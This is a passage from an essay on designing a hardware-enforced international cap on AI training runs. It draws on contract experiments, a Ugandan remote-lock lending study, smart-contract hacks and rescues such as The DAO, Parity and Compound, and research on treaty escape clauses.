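3. The computer revealed the seller's cost. With probability 0.8 (the good state), normal work cost her 20. Otherwise (the bad state) it cost 80.
4. Under a flexible contract, the buyer chose a price from the range, and it had to be at least 95 in the bad state. A fixed price was always too low to cover the seller's cost in the bad state, so nobody traded and each side received 10.
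5. The seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost her 5 more than normal quality and reduced the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100.

If sellers cared only about money, none would pay 5 to do worse work. Buyers would then pay 35 in the good state under either contract and 95 in the bad state under a flexible one. A buyer would expect to earn 93 from a flexible contract (0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 45) and 86 from a rigid one (0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 10), and so would always choose the flexible contract.

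The participants behaved differently:

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, good state | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Average price, bad state | no trade | 98.4 |
| Normal quality, good state | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality, bad state | no trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |
| Share of all contracts | 50% | 50% |

In the good state, sellers shaded in only 6% of rigid contracts but in 25% of flexible ones, although they were paid more under the flexible contracts. When a buyer with a flexible contract paid close to the minimum, fewer than 60% of sellers delivered normal quality. Buyers had to pay at least 75 under a flexible contract to get the quality that sellers delivered for about 40 under a rigid one. Even a buyer who always picked the most profitable price could expect to earn only 73.2 from a flexible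 contract, compared with 77.9 from a rigid one.

Most sellers behaved as the theory predicts. Of the 68, 27 never shaded and 24 shaded only under flexible contracts. Another seven shaded once under a rigid contract but more often under flexible ones. The remaining ten clearly did not fit the theory. Buyers gradually chose rigid contracts more often, from 38% of the time in the first period to 56% in the last. About half of them said afterwards that they had chosen flexible contracts to avoid the risk of earning only 10.

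Only buyers did better under rigid contracts. The combined profits of buyers and sellers were 96.0 under rigid contracts and 96.1 under flexible ones, so the losses from shading about equalled the gains from trading in the bad state. If people had behaved the same way at other probabilities, rigid contracts would have remained better for buyers until the probability of the bad state reached about 48%. For buyers and sellers together, the break-even probability would have been about 24%, not far above the 20% used in the experiment. Fehr and colleagues note that other parameters could easily reverse the result.

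The comparison between a rigid and a revisable cap on training runs left out shading. In the good state, the two sides earned about 7% less under flexible contracts than under rigid ones. If resentment reduced the two blocs' payoff by the same share of the 100 that the cap is worth in ordinary times, the rigid cap would be better only when the chance of an unforeseen case was below about 4%. Shading alone is therefore a fairly weak argument for locking an agreement that has to last for years. This estimate is rough, partly because the buyer alone chose the price under the experiment's flexible contract, while a cap that needs both governments' signatures gives neither that power.

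### A narrower range

The experimenters also ran sessions in which the flexible contract's upper limit was 95 instead of 140. This made 95 the only possible price in the bad state. Sellers received slightly less than before, but normal quality rose from 70% to 95%. In the good state, normal quality rose from 75% to 81% even though buyers paid 46.8 on average instead of 51.1. Sellers seem to have stopped hoping for prices that the contract no longer allowed.

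With the narrower range, a buyer could expect about 77 from a flexible contract, almost as much as from a rigid one. The share of buyers choosing rigid contracts fell to 37%.

This is encouraging for agreements that allow changes only within a range set in advance, such as a cap on computation that the blocs may raise up to a stated limit. However, the experimenters could choose exactly the right limit because they had invented both possible costs. Negotiators who can't foresee the emergency don't know how wide the range must be, and a range that is too narrow fails in the same way as a rigid cap.

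### When no market has set the terms

Sellers did not punish buyers for choosing rigid contracts, although these contracts gave sellers a small share of the gains and no trade at all in the bad state. Most theories of fairness would predict punishment. Fehr and colleagues think the auction explains why it didn't happen. Because sellers had competed for the contract, they seem to have accepted the low price as the result of market competition and not blamed the buyer for it.

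To check this, the experimenters removed the auction. The computer drew the fixed prices and lower limits at random from the results of the earlier auctions, so the terms were as good or bad as before, but competition no longer justified them. Under rigid contracts, sellers delivered normal quality 84% of the time, down from 94%. Rigid contracts were no longer clearly more profitable for buyers, who chose them only 28% of the time.

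The effect was stronger in a companion experiment with 136 participants. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, showed each buyer the randomly drawn price before the buyer chose a type of contract.

| | Auction | Random terms, revealed after the choice | Random terms, revealed before the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal quality, rigid contracts | 94% | 84% | 67% |
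| Normal quality, flexible contracts, good state | 75% | 78% | 75% |
| Share choosing rigid contracts | 50% | 28% | 18% |

In the last column, buyers earned 68.8 from rigid contracts and 71.2 from flexible ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The share choosing rigid contracts fell from 21% at the start to 9% at the end. The 2011 article suggests that the buyer's knowledge mattered because a seller may forgive a buyer who fixed the price without knowing what it would be, but not one who saw a low price and chose to lock it in.

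Two rival blocs would be closer to the situation in the last column, because no other superpower can compete to sign the agreement and each bloc knows what the terms will do to its rival. A government that feels pushed into a cap may resent it even if the chips enforce it strictly. If the locks work, it can't shade on the number of operations, but it can delay reports, make inspections difficult or keep old unlocked chips in storage. On this evidence, rigid terms would not be enough to prevent such behaviour.

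The experiments do not settle the matter, because nobody in them negotiated. Sellers in the last two columns received terms from a random draw, while governments would have negotiated every clause. Governments might regard terms they helped write as fair, or they might resent what they were forced to concede. The participants were also students in Zurich who earned around 50 to 60 Swiss francs and dealt with strangers. Governments deal with the same rival for decades, which gives them a stronger reason to keep its goodwill and more opportunities to take revenge.

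The rigid contracts also could not be renegotiated, even in the bad state, when a higher price would have benefited both sides. The 2011 article leaves open whether people would agree to such a change, whether it would cause resentment, and whether sellers would use the opportunity for hold-up. *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), by the same team, allowed informal agreements and later renegotiation. The main pattern held, but the new options changed how people judged the results, even when nobody used them. An amendment procedure might similarly affect what two blocs expect from each other, even if they never amend anything.

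### Lying when honesty pays

In 2009, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested Moore and Repullo's announce-and-challenge mechanism on 348 students in Melbourne. They published the results in 2018 in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*.

Each buyer received a container worth either 70 or 20 to him. Both traders could learn which it was, and the buyer then announced a value. If the seller accepted the announcement, he paid half of it. If she challenged it, a computerised arbitrator fined him 25 at once and offered him the container at a new price, 25 after a low announcement and 75 after a high one. The seller received the fine if he accepted the offer and had to pay 25 herself if he refused. For a buyer whose container was worth 70, the payoffs were:

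| Announcement | No challenge | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful (70) | 35 | −25 |
| False (20) | 60 | 20 |

(The table assumes that after a challenge, an honest buyer refuses the offer and a liar accepts it, which is the best response in each case.)

Sellers and buyers handled the later stages almost perfectly. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and only 4.1% of truthful high announcements. At those rates, honesty was worth about 32.5 on average and lying about 22.6. Yet buyers with a valuable container lied 30.8% of the time, and still did so about a quarter of the time in the last four periods.

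Buyers' expectations seem to explain this. Aghion and colleagues ran further sessions in which they paid buyers to state their beliefs accurately. On average, buyers thought a truthful high announcement had a 30.4% chance of being challenged, but the actual rate in those sessions was 9.1%. They thought a lie had a 58.7% chance of being challenged, but the actual rate was 85%. A buyer with those average beliefs would expect a payoff of about 17 from telling the truth and 36 from lying.

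More surprisingly, in 72.7% of the cases where a buyer told the truth, his stated beliefs also implied that lying would have paid better. Many people therefore seem to have told the truth because they disliked lying, and the fines mattered less than they do in the theory.

Experience reduced lying less than one might expect, because a buyer who always lies never learns what would have happened if he had been honest. In further sessions of 30 or 40 periods, the rate of lying was still close to 40% near the end.

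Enforcement in this experiment was automatic. The computer collected every fine and the traders could not agree to cancel one, as in Holden and Malani's smart contracts, but the mechanism failed in nearly a third of cases. Automatic enforcement can't make a buyer believe that his partner will challenge only when she should, even though it guarantees that a penalty will follow a challenge.

### A little doubt about the facts

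The experimenters then made the information slightly unreliable. Each container held 20 coloured balls, and each trader saw one drawn at random. With no noise, all the balls in a valuable container were red. With 5% noise, one was blue, so each trader's signal was wrong one time in twenty and the two traders saw the same colour about 90% of the time.

| Chance that a signal is wrong | Buyers who saw a high signal and announced a low value | Sellers who saw a low signal and challenged a low announcement |
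|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 45.9% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 52.2% | 18.8% |

In separate sessions, the experimenters reduced the noise from 5% to 1%. Buyers lied about as often as in the 5% sessions, and sellers challenged honest low announcements 10.3% of the time.

Two rival intelligence services would rarely agree on the origin of 99 out of 100 cyberattacks, so their governments would probably face more doubt than these students did.

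A simpler design, in which sellers could not challenge a high announcement, worked better because an honest buyer had nothing to fear. Among participants who already had ten periods of practice, the rate of lying fell to 7.1% without noise and 27.0% with 10% noise. High announcements don't need checking because they cost the buyer money. In an AI agreement, the equivalent would be to bar challenges to any announcement that tightens only the announcing bloc's own obligations. But this design works only when just one side's information matters, or when both sides' values move together. So it may not suit a dispute over whether an emergency justifies lifting the cap, which may depend on what each government knows about its own systems.

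Maskin suggested an objection that the experimenters mention in their conclusion. People who write their own contract can first discuss how they will use it, which might give them confidence in each other. The students had no such conversation. Governments would have years of talks, expert advice and probably rehearsals, so they might understand the mechanism much better. However, they might use it for real only once, during a crisis, and could not learn from dozens of rounds with small losses. The Melbourne results do not show how much either difference would matter, although the difficulty of trusting an opponent's judgment seems unlikely to disappear when the stakes rise.

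### Large fines and retaliation

A larger fine should deter lying, but it also gives the person fined more reason to be angry. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines led people to retaliate even against legitimate challenges. Retaliation undermines the mechanism because a seller gains from challenging a lie only if the buyer then accepts the new offer. A seller who expects the buyer to refuse out of spite will not challenge the lie.

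In the Melbourne experiment, if a buyer caught lying accepted the offer, he would earn 20 and the seller would earn 50. If he refused, each of them would lose 25. Revenge would cost him 45 and the seller 75, so he would pay 60 cents for every dollar the seller lost. Aghion and colleagues chose these amounts so that few people would want revenge. They cite estimates that people would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar belonging to someone who had rightly challenged them. The estimates are based on data from Fehr, Powell and Wilkening's *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, an earlier version of the retaliation study.

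The high rate of accepted offers in Melbourne is therefore partly due to the payoffs. If a mechanism made revenge cost only 30 cents per dollar, then by those estimates some liars would retaliate, sellers would have less reason to challenge, and more buyers would get away with lying.

Fehr and colleagues added this desire for revenge to the theory, then designed a new mechanism that achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficient trade. Their result suggests that people can build a working mechanism if they account for anger from the beginning. It also counts against the idea that raising the penalty always makes a contract safer.

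A participant in these experiments who wanted revenge could only refuse a trade, whereas a government that lost a large deposit could impose tariffs, expel inspectors or attack the chips' security. But a government also has many officials who can calm each other down, and it may care more about its long-term interests than an angry participant does. The experiments can't show which of these differences would matter more, but they give designers a reason to consider, before setting a fine, what the losing side could do outside the agreement.

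### A remote lock on solar panels

Outside the laboratory, the clearest test of automatic enforcement comes from consumer lending. *Digital Collateral* (2024), by the economists Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram, studied school-fee loans in Uganda to households with home solar systems, which the lender could switch off remotely if a borrower fell behind. Remote shutoff replaced physical repossession, which is too expensive for small loans.

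The researchers needed to separate two reasons why a lock might reduce default. It may discourage people who don't expect to repay from taking the loan at all (selection), or it may give the same people a stronger reason to pay (behaviour). They therefore randomly assigned customers to different offers:

- Some customers received an offer of a loan secured by the lock.
- Others received an offer of a loan without it.
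- A third group received an offer of a secured loan, and those who accepted then learned that the lender would not use the lock.

The second and third groups had the same loan but had accepted different offers, so a difference in their repayment reflects selection, meaning who accepted each offer. Comparing the first and third groups, which had accepted the same offer but faced different consequences, shows how those consequences affected borrowers' behaviour.

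Securing the loan with the lock cut the default rate by 19 percentage points and, in the published version of the study, raised the lender's rate of return by 49 points. About a third of the reduction in default, or roughly 6 points, came from selection, and two thirds, or roughly 13 points, came from behaviour. Access to the secured loans also increased school enrolment and spending on school, and the researchers found no damage to the households' overall finances.

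These results partly address Levy's worry that cheap enforcement hurts people with little money. Here it made lending profitable enough to offer, and the families who borrowed benefited on average. Some may still have been worse off, such as a household that lost its lighting in a week when money was short.

The lock was mild. The lender did not destroy or remove anything, and a household that caught up on its payments got its electricity back. If the system locked out someone by mistake, the lender could switch it on again. A temporary lockout controlled by a company that wants to be repaid limits the harm from an unforeseen case, which a rigid cap on training runs does not. The Ugandan experiment is therefore good evidence for automatic enforcement that a human can reverse. It did not test a penalty that destroys the borrower's money or a lock that nobody can open.

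Borrowers also differ from states in ways that affect the result. The lock applied only to the household, which could not retaliate, and the lender owned the system that enforced the contract. Between two blocs of states, locks would apply to both sides, each could try to break the hardware, and neither would accept its rival as the operator of the enforcement system.

Selection might even be harmful in a treaty. A lender gains when people who would have defaulted turn down the loan. Governments that plan to cheat may likewise refuse to install locks in their chips, and the others would learn something from their refusal. But an agreement to cap training runs does little good if the government most likely to exceed the cap doesn't join.

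## What happened when blockchain contracts met cases their authors had missed

The solar lender in Uganda could always turn a household's power back on. Many smart contract developers have instead tried to write programs that nobody can stop or change once they hold other people's money. When Nick Szabo proposed smart contracts in 1994, he wanted them to "minimize exceptions both malicious and accidental" and reduce the need for trusted intermediaries. Zinovyeva, Reule and Härdle (2021) note in *Understanding Smart Contracts* that the idea stayed mostly theoretical until blockchains arrived.

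People have since put billions of dollars into such programs, and thieves have taken some of it by finding cases that the programmers missed. Elem and Talmon (2026) compiled 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*. In 601 of them, with losses of $9.6 billion, an emergency power could in principle have limited the damage. Somebody used one in 130 of those 601 incidents, or 22%, but these accounted for 78% of the losses, so people have tended to step in when the sums were large.

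### The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum, the first blockchain designed for smart contracts. It had no managers. Investors bought in with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to back. The program then paid the projects they chose. *Smart Contracts* (O'Hara, 2017) reports that the fund raised $150 million in May 2016 and held about one-seventh of the ether in circulation.

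In June an attacker took about $55 million through a flaw in the withdrawal code. The attacker's program requested a withdrawal, then requested another before The DAO had recorded the first payment, and repeated this many times. The code allowed every withdrawal, although no investor had meant it to. O'Hara points out that if the code is the contract, the attacker kept to it, and anyone who took the money back would be in breach.

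The withdrawn ether went into a subsidiary account and stayed there long enough for others to act. Friendly hackers tried to recover it with attacks of their own, but Fortune (2016) reported that they only partly succeeded. The full remedy was a hard fork, a change to the rules by which the network's computers accept new ledger entries. Operators who install the new software then follow one version of the ledger, while those who refuse stay on the other.

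Five days before the fork, Wilcke (2016) explained the plan in *To fork or not to fork*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog. At a set point in the ledger, all the ether in The DAO and its offshoots would move to a new contract, which would pay investors one ether for every 100 of their DAO tokens. Wilcke wrote that little time was left and that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. A vote among ether holders would set the default option in the main software, but each operator could still choose the other option.

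The change took effect on 20 July 2016 and moved about 12 million ether. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners, the operators who then added new entries, were on the changed ledger. Some of the community kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic, with the attacker's gains intact. In their declaration of independence, which Ethereum Classic still publishes, they promise a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". A week after the change, Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, committed the foundation's resources to the changed ledger and said the foundation had never opposed the existence of other ledgers.

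The parties to The DAO's contract could not change it, but the people who ran the network overruled it, although nothing in its code provided for that.

### Parity, 2017

The software company Parity Technologies gave away a wallet program that released ether only when several people had signed. In July 2017 thieves used a bug to steal over $30 million from these wallets, and Parity replaced the code. In the new version, each wallet was a small contract that relied on a large shared contract, the library, for its main functions. *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* (2017), by the law firm Proskauer, explains that Parity forgot to register an owner for the library. Somebody pointed this out in August, but Parity did nothing.

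In November a user called devops199 registered as the library's owner and then triggered its deletion function. Every wallet that relied on the library could no longer move money. Bitcoinist counted 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether, worth over $150 million at the time. The owners could not connect their wallets to a new library, because the code had no function for it. This case was simpler than The DAO's in one respect, because there was no thief to take the ether back from and nobody doubted who owned it. A researcher told Fortune (2017) that only a hard fork could bring the library back.

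*EIP-999*, proposed in April 2018, would have restored the code at that one address. CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* quoted a supporter, Johnson, who favoured rescues when the cost is low compared with the sum, the owner is unambiguous and the funds are definitely stuck. He thought the Parity case met all three tests. Phifer, Levy and Youngblom (2018) had already suggested a standard format for requests to recover lost funds in *EIP-867*.

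One participant in the *EIP-999* discussion said that people rejected the general procedure because rescues should be rare exceptions, and rejected the single rescue because it favoured the well connected. Bitcoinist reported that ether holders voted against the rescue by 330 to 300. Parity promised not to split the network over the matter, according to Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech Has No Intention of Splitting Ethereum Over 513000 Stranded ETH*, and nobody ever restored the library.

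Several differences help explain why the network rescued The DAO's investors and not Parity's customers. One obvious difference was the sum, since Parity's loss was about 4% of the ether that the DAO fork had moved. The DAO's attacker would also soon have been able to spend the money, whereas Parity's ether would stay locked indefinitely, so nobody had to decide whether to recover it. And by 2018 everyone had seen a fork divide the community.

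### Compound, 2021

Compound is a lending program whose users govern it by voting with a token called COMP. In 2021 every change to its code took about seven days, with two for review, three for voting and two for a time lock before the change took effect. The delay gives users time to withdraw their money if voters approve a hostile change.

At the end of September 2021, an update that had passed through this whole procedure mistakenly let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. About 280,000 tokens, then worth roughly $80 million, were at risk. Compound had an emergency key, but it could halt only functions such as borrowing, not COMP payments. Robert Leshner, a co-founder, announced that nobody could stop the payments and that any repair would need the seven-day process. Meanwhile, somebody used a function open to everyone to move about 200,000 more tokens into the faulty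 contract. The repair took effect more than a week after the mistake. Some recipients returned their tokens when Leshner asked, and others kept them.

Everyone could see the fault and the voters wanted to fix it, but the repair had to go through the same procedure as an attack would have. That procedure had also failed to catch the original mistake, which went unnoticed through an equally long public waiting period.

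### The escape valves that builders adopted

After such episodes, many developers stopped relying on the wider network to rescue them and wrote powers of intervention into the contracts.

**Upgradeable code** splits a contract in two. Users interact with a proxy, a contract at a fixed address that holds the money and passes each request to a second contract containing the rules. An administrator can point the proxy to a new set of rules. With this design, Parity's customers could have connected their wallets to another library.

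**Pause keys** let a person or committee halt a contract, or one of its functions, until somebody finds the problem. Liqwid, a lending program, gave its core team a switch that one signature could trigger within 5 to 15 minutes, alongside a slower key that needs four signatures. Curve, an exchange, limited its emergency committee to a few actions and did not let it block withdrawals.

**Time locks and votes** restrain whoever can rewrite the rules. Builders often combine them with a pause key, so that the program can be stopped quickly even though changing it is slow. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that certain guardians can also bypass the time lock to insert new code.

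In November 2025 an attack on Balancer, another exchange, came close to a natural experiment. Balancer's team could pause its pools of money only for a fixed period, so that the code would eventually become immutable. Elem and Talmon report that this power had expired in the older pools, where the theft succeeded, but that the team paused trading in the newer ones and contained the loss. They recommend that the power to pause expire only when the code has passed stated security tests.

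The same attack revealed gaps in the emergency powers. Sonic, a blockchain that held some of the stolen funds, froze the suspected addresses within two hours, but the freeze blocked only direct transfers. The attacker signed approvals that let a different address collect the money, and 78.5% of it was lost. StakeWise, which had issued some of the stolen tokens, recovered $20.7 million. Its seven-member emergency committee destroyed the tokens in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements to an account its users controlled. The team then asked for a vote to give up this power.

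### Who froze the money in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 a thief took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on a blockchain called Sui. Sui's validators, the operators who process its transactions, refused to handle anything from two of the thief's addresses, which froze $162 million. Moving the money back required a change to Sui's software, so Cetus asked for a vote. Validators and others with 90.9% of the stake (the currency that people lock up to secure the network) voted yes, and the foundation behind Sui abstained to stay neutral. The money went to an account that required four of six signatures. The outcome resembled The DAO's, except that the operators froze the money before the vote.

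Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has a standing Security Council for emergencies. In April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ether stolen from Kelp DAO. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), in a single step the council replaced one of the network's contracts, used the new version to freeze the funds, and restored the original. Only a vote can release the money. The frozen ether was about a quarter of the $292 million stolen, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

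Token votes can themselves be the weak point. In September 2026 somebody spent $20,199 on enough tokens to pass a proposal on Neutron, a little-used blockchain that was being wound down to maintenance. The proposal gave the buyer control of two applications holding over $9 million. Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* reports that operators paused Neutron, and that operators of the neighbouring Cosmos Hub stopped their own chain for more than 24 hours to trap part of the stolen money. Nobody else could use the Cosmos Hub during the halt, and the attacker still got away with about a fifth.

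In the largest case, these powers reached only some of the stolen assets. On 29 October 2026 a thief moved about $6.36 billion out of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within 20 minutes. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that the companies that issue dollar-backed tokens froze about $2.67 billion, and Arbitrum's council froze a little more. Another $2.4 billion or so was in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer that could freeze them.

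### How many contracts people can change

Most smart contracts are hard to alter, if every contract counts equally. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) found that 14.2% of the 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum in September 2022 were active proxies. But many proxies are only cheap copies that always point to the same rules, and *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) classed just 3% of 44 million contracts as upgradeable. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found that 6.4% of contracts with published source code were proxies. *Proxion* (2024) found that 99.7% of proxies had never changed their rules, although 51,925 had.

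*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* examined the 500 contracts with the most ether and found that those with signs of an administrator's key held a total of about 2.5 million ether. This is probably an overcount, because the paper identified these contracts by records of a change of owner, and an owner who permanently gives up the key leaves the same kind of record.

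Whole blockchains can have such powers too. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 networks, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and 19 more could after minor changes. VeChain, one of the networks listed, objected that its operators can block addresses only under a rule its community voted for.

These counts do not show how many people hold the keys. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) examined thefts from bridges, contracts that hold assets on one blockchain while substitutes circulate on another. In several of the thefts, a rule that seemed to require many independent signers depended on one organisation.

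| Bridge | Date of theft | Formal safeguard | Actual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | March 2022 | 5 of 9 signatures | One company had four keys and an old permission to use a fifth |
| XLink | May 2024 | One key | No second signature and no time lock |
| Force Bridge | June 2025 | 3 of 4 signatures | One operator ran all the signers |
| Shibarium | September 2025 | 12 validator keys | Ten were in one cloud account |
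| AFX Trade | July 2026 | Two thirds of 7 validators | One internal system could control all seven |

Ronin lost $625 million, and six days went by before anyone noticed.

### Speed against safety

Elem and Talmon had reliable timings for 52 interventions.

| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to contain the damage | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38% |
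| A council with a limited mandate | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or community decision | 5 | days to weeks | 88% |

The last row does not show that votes stop thefts, because its five cases include The DAO and Cetus, where the money was already stuck when the community decided what to do with it. With so few cases, the gap between key holders and councils could also reflect the kinds of attack each group faced.

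Their model adds up the costs of an emergency power. It counts a standing cost *C*, which users bear even in quiet years because somebody could abuse the power. If an attack comes, with probability *p*, there is also the damage per minute *D* for the time *T* until somebody stops it, and a one-off disruption *B* to bystanders:

expected cost = *C* + *p* × (*T* × *D* + *B*).

Take a contract that holds $50 million and faces a 10% yearly chance of an attack that drains $100,000 a minute. These figures are invented, and *B* is left at zero. Key holders who need 30 minutes lose $3 million in an attack, or $0.3 million a year on average. A council that needs 75 minutes loses $0.75 million a year. A seven-day vote loses everything, because the contract is empty after little more than eight hours, and this costs $5 million a year. (The formula taken literally would put the loss from one attack at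 $1 billion, since it has no upper limit on the damage.)

The council is therefore much better than the vote, and only $0.45 million a year worse than the key holders. If the holders' keys can move all the money, and concentrating them adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of theft, the added risk costs $0.5 million a year and the council is the better choice. That cost is lower if the keys can only pause the contract, because a thief could cause a nuisance but couldn't take the money.

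### The defenders' reply

Defenders of immutable contracts answer that users chose these programs because nobody could change them, and that each reversal takes this away. Hacking Distributed (2017) made this argument in technical detail against Parity's early rescue plans, which would have let creators put new code at the address of a deleted contract. In one example, an exchange deletes its contract to protect its users from an attack. Some customers' programs keep sending money to the old address, and a former employee who kept the right key installs new code there and collects it. Programmers had checked their contracts on the assumption that deleted code stays deleted. The post recommended that any rescue of past losses be a separate fork for named contracts, after a long public review, but took no side on whether to recover the lost money.

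Discretion also attracts people who want to influence it. A participant in the *EIP-999* debate pointed out that Parity stood to gain so much from a rescue that a less honest company would have had good reason to offer bribes. The purchase of Neutron's vote for the price of a used car suggests that this fear was reasonable. Others thought a rescue would reward carelessness, because Parity had ignored a warning.

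Those who hold emergency powers also use them for reasons other than programming errors. In January 2026 Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar token, froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

The record partly supports the defenders. The DAO's reversal did not lead to many others on Ethereum, as the Parity vote shows, and Elem and Talmon found that public opinion on interventions was roughly neutral, though their software scored 271 online posts by their wording, which is a crude measure. But when an override depends on how many people care and how soon they must act, users can't rely on either the contract standing or someone rescuing them. With a procedure written down in advance, they would at least know which keys they are trusting.

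### From ledgers to chips

Some lessons from these cases do not transfer to agreements between governments. The DAO's investors got their money back because their contract ran on a network whose operators could install different software. Rules built into hardware do not run on such a network, so if two blocs lost the ability to amend a cap on training runs, no outside operators could change it for them. The nearest equivalent would be the chip manufacturers. If they kept the power to override the locks, both blocs would have to trust them, and intelligence services would try to steal their keys.

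Disagreement was also less disruptive on Ethereum than it would be between states. Those who rejected the reversal kept their own ledger, and both versions still exist. Two blocs can't each follow a different version of a cap meant to restrain both.

Most emergency powers on blockchains are powers to stop something. Halting a contract does limited harm, so builders can safely give that power to a few people who act fast. In the attack on power grids, the two governments instead need permission to do something the chips forbid, and a stolen or misused key that grants this permission could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Binance also promised to repay its customers' stolen money, but repayment can't undo the harm of a hospital losing power.

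The evidence about keys carries over best. If an agreement has only two approvers, an attacker needs to steal very few signatures, and Ronin and Force Bridge show that the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many independent people control them. A government that kept its signing key, its backup and its testing system on the same network would repeat Shibarium's mistake.

A time lock on every change to the ruleset would give each bloc time to inspect a proposed update, but Compound's experience suggests it would also delay the repair of a bad one by just as long. The blocs could exempt corrections that restore a previous version, since both sides have already tested it. This exemption would not have fully solved Compound's problem, because some of the tokens were gone before anyone could vote. It also would not help with the attack on the power grids, because no earlier version allows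 a large enough run.

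## How automatic penalties have fared in treaties and public budgets

Governments often write automatic penalties into treaties and budget laws because they expect to be unwilling to impose them later, a problem of time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. A treaty relies on officials to carry out its penalties, whereas a blockchain program carries out its own, so the history of treaties shows whether people let an automatic penalty run once it begins to hurt. Many trade agreements let governments obtain a temporary exemption in return for compensation, which offers evidence on whether exits undermine an agreement or help it last.

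### Paying for a temporary escape

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) try to explain why almost all trade agreements contain an escape clause, even though such a clause seems to weaken the parties' commitments.

In their model, two countries trade, and each government sets its trade barriers every year. Both do better with low barriers than with high ones, but either could gain for a while by raising its own. The size of this temptation, *B*, depends on how hard domestic firms are lobbying for protection. Each government knows its own situation this year but cannot predict later years.

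Without an escape clause, only the threat that one breach will end the agreement for good keeps the barriers low. This works if the largest temptation that could ever arise satisfies

*B* < *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (*P* − *N*),

where *P* is the expected yearly value of cooperation, *N* is the expected yearly value of a tariff war, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much a government cares about next year compared with this one. One sufficiently bad year breaks the agreement.

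An escape clause lets a government raise its barriers if it openly accepts a penalty *k* and lowers them again the year after. The other side does not retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself one day. A government keeps its barriers low when *B*, its gain this year from raising them, is below *k*. When *B* is higher, it can either use the clause or leave the agreement for good. Both choices bring the same gain this year, so the choice between them does not depend on the size of *B*. The government uses the clause as long as *k* is less than what the agreement's future is worth to it.

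Suppose, with invented figures, that this future is worth 40 and the temptation is 5 in an ordinary year and 60 in a rare bad one.

| Cost of escape | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Escapes, 2 ahead | Escapes, 57 ahead |
| 20 | Keeps barriers low | Escapes, 40 ahead, then returns |
| 50 | Keeps barriers low | Leaves for good |

If using the escape clause cost 3, both governments would use it every year, and the agreement would soon be worth nothing. If it cost 50, a government in a bad year would get 10 now and 40 later by paying, but 60 by walking out. It would therefore walk out, and the agreement would end in the first bad year. If each government has a 10% chance each year of having a bad one, the chance that both get through ten years without a bad year is about 12%.

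The cost also needs no enforcer, whereas an escrow agent would have to hold the exit price between the two blocs. A country pays because it wants to stay in, and the international institution only has to check the payment and inform the others.

Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that states bargain harder over a deal's initial terms when they expect to live with them for a long time. If either side can temporarily suspend its duties, those terms matter less.

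Their evidence fits the model but does not test it. Under the world trade rules, a government that invokes the main escape clause has to compensate the exporters it hurts or accept equivalent retaliation. American industries brought 92 cases under the domestic version of this clause between 1975 and 1990, and 13 of those cases led to protection. Antidumping duties, which a government may impose on goods sold at less than fair value, require no compensation, and governments around the world had used them more than 2,000 times since 1970. Governments seem to use an exit more often when it requires no compensation, although the two counts cover different countries and periods.

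For a cap on training runs, the hardest assumption to accept is that the parties can return to their earlier positions. A government that raises a tariff can lower it the following year, but a bloc that has trained a model above the cap still has the model, so its rival has much less reason to tolerate the escape.

### Exits in treaties generally

Treaties can offer exits other than escape clauses, such as withdrawal clauses. For *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that the use of escape clauses varies greatly, even among agreements on the same subject. Withdrawal clauses, which some scholars had dismissed as boilerplate, follow clearer patterns. She found systematic differences in both the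 length of notice and the time that must pass before anyone can withdraw.

States also write expiry dates into agreements. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos showed that they do this more often when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and less often when it is costly. Rosendorff and Milner had expected expiry dates and planned renegotiation to be rarer than escape clauses because they thought escape clauses were less costly.

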